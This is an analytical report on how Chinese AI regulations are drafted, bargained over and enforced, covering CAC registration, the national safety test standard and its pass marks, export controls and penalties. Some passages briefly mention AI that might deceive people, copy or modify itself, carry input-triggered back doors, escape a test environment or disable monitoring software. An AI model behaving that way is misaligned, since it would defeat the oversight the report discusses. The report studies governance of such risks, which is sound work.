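One method, which Sheehan (2023) calls reverse engineering in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, is to break a finished rule into its terms and requirements and trace each one back through official documents, academic debate, corporate lobbying and the news. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" to a campaign in party media against ByteDance's news app Toutiao. The method works well for finding out where an idea came from, but less well for finding out who removed one, because a deleted clause leaves nothing in the final text to trace.

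Interviews can fill some of that gap. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of them, along with hundreds of media reports and party documents. But an official usually knows only one ministry's side of a dispute, and a scholar who advised the regulators has reason to overstate how closely they listened. Dates and texts are therefore the most reliable evidence about bargaining. Accounts of which ministry wanted what, and why, are still partly speculation.

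### The 2023 rule before and after

The CAC issued the draft alone on 11 April 2023. The table compares DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of that draft with the July text, using a side-by-side Chinese version by Cai Peng (2023) of the law firm Zhong Lun.

| Subject | April draft | July text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities | Softer |
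| Outputs | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable | Softer |
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and services for the public | Services for the public, with an explicit exemption for other development and use | Narrower, or only clearer |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Narrower |
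| Unacceptable output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar methods | Stop illegal output promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities | Mixed |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors | Narrower |
| Profiling of users | Ban on profiling from their inputs and usage | No such ban | Softer |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension | Softer |
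| Political content | List of prohibited content | Adds harm to national security and interests, and damage to the national image | Mostly wider |
| Issuing agencies | CAC | CAC and six others | More signatories |

The accuracy clauses changed the most. The April wording would have put every lab in breach from the start, because no developer can guarantee that all the training data it scrapes from the internet is true or that its chatbot will never make something up. The July wording requires labs to work toward accuracy rather than guarantee it, so a lab can now defend itself by showing what it did to clean its data, even if its model still makes errors.

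The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. In English, the draft covers research and development as well as public services, but the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering research and development only when they lead to a public service. On that reading, the draft never applied to models that a lab kept for itself, and the July exemption clarified the scope rather than narrowing it. The other ministries would then not be to blame for the gap in the rules on internal models, since the CAC may never have meant to fill it.

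Some accounts overstate the softening. The Chinese text still requires a provider to correct the model, through further training or other measures, and only the three-month deadline disappeared. Sun and Zeng leave out this requirement in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, writing that a provider now merely has to stop illegal content, cease transmitting it, remove it and report it. The reporting duty was new, as was a duty to give inspectors whatever technical and data support they need.

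The CAC gave up nothing important on politics. It dropped a vague ban on content that might upset economic or social order, but the list of prohibited political content otherwise grew, and the July text applied it to users as well as providers. The July text also dropped a mention of malicious software, which is relevant to severe risks. The draft had required providers to cut off users for abuses that included writing it, whereas the July text refers only to illegal activities. Those will usually still include writing malware, and neither version mentioned weapons.

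### Why the draft softened

The first possible explanation is pressure from agencies that promote development, which seem to have influenced the July text. Three new articles encourage innovation, shared computing power, public training data and home-grown chips, which are matters for the NDRC and the industry and science ministries. The text also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the draft did not. Another new clause leaves news, publishing and film to separate rules, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) suggested that those rules might be tighter. The broadcasting regulator, which signed the rule, had an obvious interest in keeping control of those areas.

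The longer list of signatories is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding co-signers was routine. Sheehan records that the CAC also issued the drafts on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis alone and gained co-signers for the final texts. But the NDRC, the science ministry and the education ministry, which signed in 2023, had signed neither earlier rule. Comparing those two earlier drafts with their final texts in the same detail would help to show whether co-signing softens a rule by itself or only when the economy is weak.

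Companies and scholars also pushed for changes. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments, and many of these appear in the July text. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Sun and Zeng write that Xiaomi, SenseTime and several other companies also seem to have had influence, along with research institutes affiliated with the industry ministry. The institutes' involvement makes it hard to separate lobbying from bargaining between agencies, because an institute that calls a clause unworkable may be giving its expert opinion or speaking for its ministry.

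The leadership's priorities had shifted too. Zhang cites the weak economy and American chip controls. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese labs were behind. A news report reproduced by Backer (2023) discussed the milder rules alongside official signals that the technology crackdown was over. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported that the country's second-ranking leader publicly supported big technology companies on 12 July, the day before the rules came out.

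The dates complicate this last explanation. ChatGPT had been out for more than four months when the CAC published its strict draft, so either the new priorities had not yet reached the drafters or the CAC ignored them. According to the official order, dated 10 July, the CAC's leadership meeting approved the text on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period closed. The order also records that the other six agencies agreed. The published record is consistent with two timelines. If the CAC approved the milder wording in May, most of the softening happened within six weeks of the draft and well before the public show of support in July. If the other agencies reopened the text after May, they had nearly seven weeks to change it.

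The leadership's shift probably best explains why so many clauses softened at once, since it gave the CAC a reason to accept objections it might have dismissed in 2021. Experts probably supplied much of the replacement wording, and the agencies' influence is clearest in the articles that promote the industry. As the bargaining theory predicts, the duties generally became milder, except on the subject the leadership guards most closely. But a single regulator facing the same weak economy and the same complaints from Baidu might well have softened the draft too.

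The CAC lost less influence than the two texts suggest. Between May and July 2023, its standards committee, TC260, published lists of 48 planned standards, three of them on generative AI. Sun and Zeng expected those three to shape how officials enforced the new rule. The standards that followed gave labs a clearer way to comply, though they are still highly burdensome, according to the Carnegie Endowment study. An agency that has to share the drafting of a rule can recover some of its influence through the supporting technical documents, which fewer agencies have to sign.

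### The NDRC as coordinator

No public document makes the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy, and Sheehan finds it unclear how the NDRC does the job. The best-described mechanism is the "evaluation of consistency with macro-policy orientation." According to the Carnegie Endowment study, new regulations must undergo this assessment of their possible economic effects, particularly on business confidence. The NDRC promoted these evaluations as a way to keep different departments' policies consistent.

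Such a check could change a safety rule without any public record. Suppose the CAC wanted to make labs test every large model for hacking ability before release. An economic planner could object that the test would delay launches and frighten investors, and the CAC might drop the idea before publishing a draft. The NDRC is not known to have done this to an AI rule. Still, the check covers the harm a rule might do to business, and there is no known equivalent for the harm that might result from omitting one.

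The NDRC's signature on the 2023 rule is better evidence of its growing influence than its place on the list of signatories, which follows protocol. It has since signed the ethics measures, the companion rule and the opinions on AI agents, but not the 2025 labelling measures. One possible reason is that labels have very little effect on growth. If so, the NDRC joins when a rule could slow the industry down.

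### Ethics review changes hands

The science ministry (MOST) spent several years building up AI ethics as its own field. Expert committees connected to it issued governance principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. In July 2021, MOST published a draft on the ethics of science and technology in general. The party's Central Committee and the State Council turned that draft into joint opinions in March 2022, with AI as one of three areas of particular concern. In 2023, Sheehan thought MOST might gain influence from that year's government restructuring and from growing interest in regulating AI research.

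MIIT, rather than MOST, led the AI ethics measures of March 2026, and no public account explains the change. The most likely cause is the restructuring, which moved MOST away from supervising industry. MIIT also already had technical staff who worked with AI companies. It may have lobbied for the role too, but there is no direct evidence that the two ministries fought over it.

The record only partly supports the view that MIIT, an industry ministry, took over a safety rule and weakened it. The 2022 opinions, which grew out of MOST's draft, already relied on scientists and developers to set up their own ethics bodies, so MIIT inherited self-review. The 2021 norms called for humans to keep control of AI, and the 2026 measures still require review committees to consider whether people can control a system. The change of ministry more plausibly affects enforcement, because the ministry that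 would have to object if a lab's committee approved everything is also responsible for the industry's growth.

### The contest for an AI safety institute

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and some of China's best-known AI experts wanted one too, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Singer and colleagues found little sign of official progress toward one until mid-2024. That June, Chinese speakers at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence welcomed the idea, and in July the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety.

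Several groups then seemed to bid for the role of China's AI safety institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced one safety network in June 2024, presented a similar one at the United Nations in September, and later led an institute for the city of Beijing. Months passed without the government officially choosing one.

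The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Besides CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy and another body under MIIT, the China Center for Information Industry Development. The center had little connection to AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development interests. As of June 2025, CnAISDA had no visible staff or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. By contrast, the British institute started with £50 million a year and has had more than 100 staff.

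CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. Some of its members test models, including checking whether they give advice on making dangerous chemicals, but CnAISDA itself has no mandate to test models, and labs don't have to submit models to it.

Bureaucratic rivalry may explain why China chose a network, since a network spares the leadership from picking a winner. But Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so a network needn't be a symptom of Chinese fragmentation. Rivalry is a weaker explanation for why the network lacks the power to test domestic models. If the government mostly wanted a seat at international meetings, as Singer and colleagues think likely, it had no need to give anyone that power. A single institute in Beijing or Shanghai might have had no more authority over DeepSeek than the network does.

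### Companies, parents and the state

These cases all centre on officials. Chen and Xu argue in *State, society, and market* (2025) that foreign scholars habitually take this focus and tend to explain every Chinese rule by the party's wish to stay in power. They analysed laws, standards, company policies and documents from social organisations in two fields, the protection of minors and content control. They conclude that the state, companies and society produce the rules together in both fields.

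Their best example is the duty to prevent addiction. China began building systems to limit children's online gaming in 2005, and parents wanted stricter limits. ByteDance later put verified users under 14 into a youth mode on Douyin, which allows 40 minutes a day and shuts them out overnight. Tencent and the video company Kuaishou helped draft a standard on AI-based internet applications for minors. The idea of preventing addiction then carried over into the generative AI rule. As Chen and Xu point out, the duty covered all users in the April 2023 draft but only minors in the July text. Public demand probably explains why the duty was kept for children, but not why it was dropped for adults. Dropping it suited companies that earn more when people stay longer.

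Companies also add restrictions that no agency asked for. Baidu's terms for Ernie Bot forbid content that "undermines international relations", and Chen and Xu found no obvious legal source for this. When a video blogger invented a story about a pupil's lost homework, the police imposed administrative penalties, but the major platforms hurt her far more by permanently closing her accounts. Chen and Xu trace this to advertisers, who don't want their products next to fakes. Alternatively, platforms may punish harshly because they can't tell how much the CAC will tolerate. The documents don't provide enough evidence to distinguish the two motives.

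The Carnegie Endowment study gives a more state-centred account, in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and favour growth when they feel economically weak. This explains the timing of policy well, including the milder text of July 2023, but it explains individual clauses less well. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders into danger, and the public was furious. Within a year, as Sheehan recounts, the rules on recommendation algorithms had gained protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, though controlling the news did not require them. Tencent also succeeded in introducing regulators to the milder term "deep synthesis".

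Chen and Xu chose fields where parents, advertisers and officials mostly want the same thing, and they acknowledge that politically sensitive areas need separate study. Severe risks are also harder for the public to see than the problems in those fields. Parents can see a child who won't put down a phone, and riders know when an app sends them through a red light, but hardly anyone outside a lab can see that a model has become better at designing pathogens. The experts who worry about this have good access to the leadership, but so far they have won a forum for international talks and no new requirements for labs.

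### The general AI law

A comprehensive AI law could settle much of what the agencies have left open. In 2023 Sheehan expected China to release one in the years ahead. The government delayed it as priorities moved towards growth, and amended its existing rules piece by piece. Meanwhile, scholars kept writing drafts. In *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, Zhang, Yang and other legal experts proposed liability for developers, providers and users who misuse AI, and would have let labs train on copyrighted material in most cases. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) dates the proposal to March 2024 and notes its special attention to "critical AI".

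Official interest has since returned. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 called for progress on AI legislation, according to Geopolitechs' *China releases AI plus policy*. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official responsible for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle, but gave no date. In March the justice minister had said only that the government would speed up its study of AI legislation.

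The words "whole life cycle" matter most for frontier labs, because they could cover training and internal use. But Wang applied them to standards and ethical norms, which may not be binding. The NDRC, the planning agency, made the announcement, but it did so at its own press conference on the five-year plan, so this doesn't show who will write the law.

Whoever writes the rules will have to decide which agency leads. The CAC runs the registration system and has the most experience with labs, but its inspectors' main expertise is in content. MIIT has more engineers, but it also has an industry to promote. The NDRC could settle disputes between them, though it has never regulated a model. A new regulator would not bring any of this history with it, but it would have to win staff and powers from all three agencies.

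Because agencies of equal rank can't give one another orders, the law would have to do more than name a leader. It would also have to specify who can stop a training run, who receives a report when a model escapes its test environment, and what happens when agencies disagree about whether to delay a release. The 2023 rule left such questions open by requiring each agency to act according to its own duties. If the law repeats that formula, there could still be no agency responsible for asking a lab about a dangerous model it hasn't released.

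## Approval before release

Officials normally first examine a new model when the lab wants to release it to the Chinese public. Registration with the CAC takes months and mainly involves checks for prohibited content. MOFCOM approves exports separately. Its review of AI exports is new, and the first two labs reportedly cleared it within a week.

### From finished model to public launch

A lab that has just trained a chatbot usually starts with an algorithm filing under the 2022 rules, which is largely a formality. Registering the model itself is much harder. *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise, draws partly on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the process. It reports that regulators kept changing the procedures and had hardly written them down. One lawyer said that practice had come first and that formal law-making might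 follow.

The clearest official account is *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide on the website of Guangzhou's industry bureau. It describes the following sequence.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lab | Contacts the provincial cyberspace office and collects the registration form |
| 2 | Lab | Tests its own model, writes a safety assessment report and prepares test accounts |
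| 3 | Lab | Submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office |
| 4 | Provincial cyberspace office | Reviews the documents and runs safety tests, then either forwards the file to Beijing or sends it back for changes |
| 5 | CAC | Reviews the documents again and makes its own technical evaluation |
| 6 | CAC | Issues a registration number and adds the service to the public register |

The file a lab submits for approval includes its privacy policy, its instructions for data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and its own test questions. The lab must also supply two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation filters and one without, so officials can see whether the model itself refuses a request or only the filters stop it. This matters for labs that publish weights, because anyone who downloads a model gets it without the filters.

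Every official in this sequence works for a cyberspace office. In the summer of 2023, regulators fell back on an older security assessment in which the police also took part. According to Bit Wise, that arrangement was temporary, and the CAC is now the only agency that enforces registration. The other six agencies that signed the 2023 measures have no step of their own in the Guangzhou procedure.

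The lawyers disagreed about what provincial offices do. Some described offices that ran their own tests, while others described offices that only passed documents to Beijing. Practice may vary by province. Some lawyers also said that the CAC hires outside bodies to do the testing. Nobody publishes the questions officials ask, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security comes first.

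The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for any step. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registration records, puts the usual time for a newly developed model at two to five months. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a lab can't really fail, because it can adjust the model and try again. The real penalty is delay, and some companies may repeat the process for a long time. Bit Wise suggests that others might launch abroad first or concentrate on business customers, which would keep officials from seeing a new model without making it safer.

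Registration also covers a family of models rather than each version. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry and that version updates are generally invisible in the records. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported a change to the details of just one registered service in September and October 2026. A lab can therefore put a far more capable model behind a chatbot that officials approved a year earlier. Under the national standard, the lab should repeat its in-house assessment after an important update. Officials may still check updates informally; Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in touch with providers after launch.

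### The lighter route

A company that builds an application directly on a registered model, such as a travel assistant that calls Qwen through a programming interface, can use a simpler procedure called *dengji* (listing). Local cyberspace offices handle it. The company submits many of the same documents but no safety assessment report.

This makes sense when the application adds little to the model, but less sense for agents. A chatbot can give bad advice about a bank account, while an agent built on the same chatbot might be able to empty the account. Whether a company qualifies for listing depends on how it accesses the model, and the Guangzhou guide has no stricter track for applications that can do more.

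The CAC had practical reasons to want a quicker route. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up with the number of files and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline registration and lower companies' compliance costs.

### What the standard tests

The lab's self-assessment follows a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard's introduction lists registration among its uses, and Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, call it the de facto benchmark for registering large models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

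The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern violations of other people's rights. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The lab writes its own test questions, within these limits:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
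|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each other risk | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with at least 20 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with at least 20 on each required topic | 300 | At most 5% refused |
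| Training data, for each type such as text or images | Not applicable | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data checked by software | At least 96% clean by hand and 98% by software |

The limit on over-refusal stops a lab from passing with a model that avoids every delicate subject. The required topics include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The model has to answer questions about them acceptably, which is harder than refusing to answer. Labs should also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly.

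TC260's 2024 predecessor to the 2025 standard, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), used nearly the same numbers. It required one more check of 1,000 questions because it tested keyword and classification-model screening separately. The 2025 standard keeps the 90% pass mark in its main text but puts the bank sizes, the samples and both refusal rates in an appendix "for reference".

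The 2024 document also warned providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these severe risks. The 2025 standard omits the warning, although TC260 was covering the same dangers at growing length in its governance framework. The drafters may have thought the framework was a better place for them. But the CAC uses the standard for registration, so the document with more influence over a launch now says less about severe risks than it did in 2024.

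The new text improves on the old one in places. For example, labs must regularly check their models for back doors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, and fix any they find.

The standard's drafters include a research institute of the police ministry and MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, alongside DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Baidu. Because the centre helped draft the standard, it is more likely to have taken the 31 risks in its own planned benchmark from the standard's list.

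### A hundred unsafe answers

If a lab uses the smallest permitted samples, its model can give unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions and still meet the 90% pass mark. The model can also answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse 15 of the 300 it should answer. In the manual check of training data, up to 160 of the 4,000 items can contain prohibited material.

The test questions target the listed risks, so one hundred unsafe answers don't mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. Under the standard, the test also covers the model's direct output, before any filter, so a service that adds good filters to such a model could be much safer than the score suggests.

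The more serious weakness is that the pass mark applies to the total, not to each risk. One of the 31 risks is endangering another person's physical or mental health, which is probably the closest match for advice on making a poison. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on this risk, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model that answered all ten dangerously would lose one percentage point. It could give 90 more unsafe answers on other subjects and still pass.

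The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A lab could write questions about nerve agents and count them under terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws", but it could also comply without writing any. If it wrote five, a random sample would include at least one about 97% of the time. If all five were sampled and the model answered each with a working recipe, its score would fall by only half a percentage point.

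The refusal test has a higher pass mark but the same problem. If 20 of the 500 questions concern terrorism, about 12 will appear in a sample of 300. A model can answer up to 15 questions it should refuse and still pass, so it could pass even if it answered all 12 about terrorism.

An average suits harms that are individually small, such as an offensive joke. For help with a weapon, one good answer to the wrong person may be enough to cause serious harm, so the standard would need a separate question bank that allows almost no failures. Even then, if a model refused all 300 of 300 randomly chosen questions, the tester could be 95% confident only that it would answer fewer than about 1% of similar ones. Testers also can't use a question bank to learn whether an agent would disable the software that monitors it. They have to give the agent tools and watch what it does.

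Officials may use their own test accounts to ask harder questions, possibly including some about weapons. But CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) finds it unclear how closely companies will follow the standards while they rush to develop new models.

### What the register shows

The CAC publishes running totals of registered services and listed applications.

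| Date | Registered services | Listed applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's additions gives the 2024 figures. The June and August totals come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

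The CAC registered only 48 new services in January and February 2026, but 133 in September and October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Listings grew even faster. From July to October, local offices listed 357 applications while the CAC registered 257 services, so most new entries now go through listing, which requires no safety assessment report. Only one of the 133 services registered in September and October offers humanlike interaction, which the July 2026 companion rule covers.

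These totals can't show how strict the CAC is, because it doesn't publish unsuccessful or abandoned applications. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr counted 305 models in China, about 45% of them registered. Bit Wise points out that research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them.

The older algorithm register is much larger, and people sometimes confuse the two. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. Companies offering generative AI directly to users accounted for 67.3% of the entries, and suppliers of generative technology to other businesses accounted for another 20%. About three-quarters of the organisations had one entry.

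The number of entries is a poor measure of a lab's importance. Pi and colleagues found two for DeepSeek and 33 for Tencent, the most of any company. Trivium China's earlier *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted three for DeepSeek and put Alibaba first with 66. The two studies probably treated subsidiaries differently.

AI registration is concentrated in a few places. Qian found that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80% of the models developed and deployed. Beijing alone had 30% of the country's registered models in January 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

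Local subsidies explain some of this. Dozens of cities in those five places pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each registration. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Qian warns that some registrations may reflect the subsidies more than any technical advance.

The subsidies also create a conflict of interest. Provincial cyberspace offices answer partly to local leaders, many of whom use the number of registered models to show how innovative their area is. There is no direct evidence that a provincial office has passed a weak model for this reason, but the incentive clearly favours approval. This makes the second review in Beijing more useful, because the CAC gains nothing from Shanghai having more models than Hangzhou.

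The public sees very little of what labs submit. The CAC's algorithm register gives basic facts about each system, such as its name, company, category and main purpose, in Word files that readers have to download and compile themselves. The CAC doesn't publish test scores or the measures a lab took to reduce risks, so outside experts can't tell whether a model barely reached 90% or passed easily, or which questions it got wrong.

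Britain's register covers algorithms that public bodies use and publishes far more about each one than China's does, but no regulator checks the entries, and a department can use a system that it hasn't registered. Pi and colleagues describe a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse, whose 2022 entry included a commitment to an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the police had shelved the tool without updating the entry. Chinese regulators can stop a launch, which does more for safety than publicity alone. But Pi and colleagues doubt whether Chinese officials can verify all the technical detail they collect, and secrecy prevents anyone else from helping.

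### The export gate

MOFCOM's approval concerns where a technology goes. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises a post explaining MOFCOM and the science ministry's draft list of 16 October 2026. The post is by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

According to the post, the ministries would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". They would ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and restrict other agents above a certain level of performance. The list also gives three thresholds for large models:

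- training that used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
- more than 2 trillion parameters;
- capability among the top ten models in the world.

Unlike CAC registration, which depends on who can use a service, these thresholds depend on how large or capable the model is, which in principle makes them better suited to severe risks. The top-ten test could be awkward to apply, because a model's rank changes whenever a rival releases something better. Rank is also a poor measure of danger, since the eleventh-best model may still be able to help with a cyberattack.

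Foreign customers could still use even a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the ministries don't count that as exporting technology. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Beijing wants more oversight when a company transfers the underlying technology or deploys it on overseas servers. Under an automatic licence, a lab could report an open-source release and go ahead at once.

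Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, even though the list is still a draft. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment. Officials could have examined the two labs' models beforehand, but six days is very little time to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and the reports mention no such test. The clearances look more like a signal to foreign customers that Chinese models would remain available.

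The list was still a draft when public comments closed on 15 November 2026. At the pace of two earlier revisions, it would become final between spring and late 2027. MOFCOM published a draft of the 2023 revision in late 2022 and the final list on 21 December 2023. A smaller revision went out for comment on 2 January 2025, as Geopolitechs reported, and the ministries' announcement of the result is dated 15 July.

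A rule may also become milder. *因时而变* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the 2023 revision cut the list from 164 technologies to 134 and narrowed some of the new frontier items after comments from industry. Two lawyers who took part in the 2026 consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft had already changed some AI controls and reflected many of the companies' concerns. Only two ministries issue this list, so a rule can evidently soften without many co-signers.

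### Two gates and the models that avoid both

The next table compares how the two approvals treat the main ways of using or releasing a model.

| What the lab does | CAC | MOFCOM and the science ministry, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a chatbot to the Chinese public | Registration, with safety tests | No control |
| Sells online access only to foreigners | No registration | Not an export |
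| Publishes the weights | No registration for publication alone | Automatic licence |
| Licenses a listed model to a foreign company that runs it on its own servers | No registration | Licence or ban |
| Keeps the model for its own engineers | No registration | No control |

The two agencies' controls hardly overlap, so together they cover more than either would alone. MOFCOM could stop a lab from licensing a powerful hacking model to a foreign company, whereas the CAC has no procedure for doing so. But in three of the five cases, including publishing weights, neither agency would test the model or seriously consider refusing permission.

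The purposes differ too. An export ban keeps a technology under Chinese control, which protects foreigners from a dangerous model only if nobody in China misuses it. MOFCOM might refuse to let a lab export a model that writes malicious code, but the lab could still use it in China. If the model later escaped its test environment, the export list would have done nothing to prevent it.

The export thresholds could still help with severe risks indirectly. To apply them, officials would have to find out how much computing power a lab used and how its model compares with the best in the world. The published CAC procedures don't specifically require this information. The CAC could use it to decide which models need tests for hacking or weapons knowledge before registration, but only if MOFCOM passed it on. The reports on the draft don't describe any plan for that.

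## Penalties and enforcement campaigns

Chinese regulators have acted against thousands of AI products since 2024. In most published cases they warned the company, ordered it to fix the problem or had its app removed from app stores. The violations concern prohibited content, missing labels, skipped registrations or security assessments, and misuse of personal data. No known penalty against a frontier lab concerns a severe risk.

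The table lists the main published cases against AI companies and developers.

| Date | Who acted | Target | Violation | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | CAC and local authorities | Several website operators | Offering ChatGPT without authorisation | Public naming and unspecified punishment |
| May 2025 | National Cybersecurity Information Center | 35 apps, including Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's Zhipu Qingyan | Unlawful collection of personal data | Public naming |
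| September 2025 | Shanghai court | Two developers of the companion app Alien Chat | Producing obscene material for profit | Criminal convictions, which they appealed |
| November 2025 | Shanghai cyberspace office | 54 apps and three websites | Misuse of generative AI | Removal of the apps; unspecified penalties for the websites |
| November 2025 | CAC | Mobile apps | Missing labels | Warnings, correction orders, removal from app stores |
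| April 2026 | CAC and local offices | Three ByteDance products | Missing labels | Summons, correction order, warning, penalties for staff |
| May 2026 | District cyberspace office in Hangzhou | Companion app EchoMe | Sexual content and weak protection of minors | Removal from app stores until corrected |
| Published September 2026 | Cyberspace authorities | A Sichuan company's WeChat mini-program | Missing labels and no security assessment | Closure |
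| Published September 2026 | Local cyberspace office | A Jiangsu company's two websites | No security assessment | Correction order, warning, discipline of staff |

Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* is the source for the 2024 cases. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) adds that the three Shanghai websites in the November 2025 action had refused to change their practices. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* covers the CAC's labelling action that month. Offices in Chongqing have also penalised four AI providers, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*.

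None of the cases in the table includes a reported fine, which is unusual for the CAC. In September 2026 it published ten recent enforcement cases, which Xinhua reproduced. Eight did not involve AI, and local offices imposed fines in six of those. One involved a Henan hospital whose systems still had 73 exploitable high-risk vulnerabilities after officials had ordered it to fix them. The two AI cases, in Sichuan and Jiangsu, brought no fine.

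The most likely reason is the legal rank of the rules. In the AI cases, the CAC mainly cited departmental rules and notices that do not set their own fines, while the other cases were based on national laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. A company that leaves its customer database open is therefore more likely to be fined than one that launches a chatbot without assessing it.

### The labels on three ByteDance products

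The most prominent action against a frontier lab came on 28 April 2026, when the CAC announced measures against three ByteDance products that it found had failed to label AI-generated content effectively. The products were Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, which lets users create virtual characters and talk to them; and Jimeng, which generates images and video.

The CAC told local offices to summon the operators, according to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026). Those offices ordered ByteDance to correct the problem, issued warnings and imposed what China Daily calls "strict penalties on responsible personnel". Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details. In the Jiangsu case, officials told the company to deal strictly with the people responsible, so ByteDance may also have had to discipline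 its own staff.

The CAC could probably have imposed a harsher penalty. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that it cited the Cybersecurity Law as well as the 2023 measures and the labelling rules. The weak penalties in the AI rules therefore don't fully explain why it imposed no fine. Trivium China's *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026) treats the announcement as public shaming. For a company as large as ByteDance, bad publicity and a summons from the agency that registers its models may well matter more than a fine.

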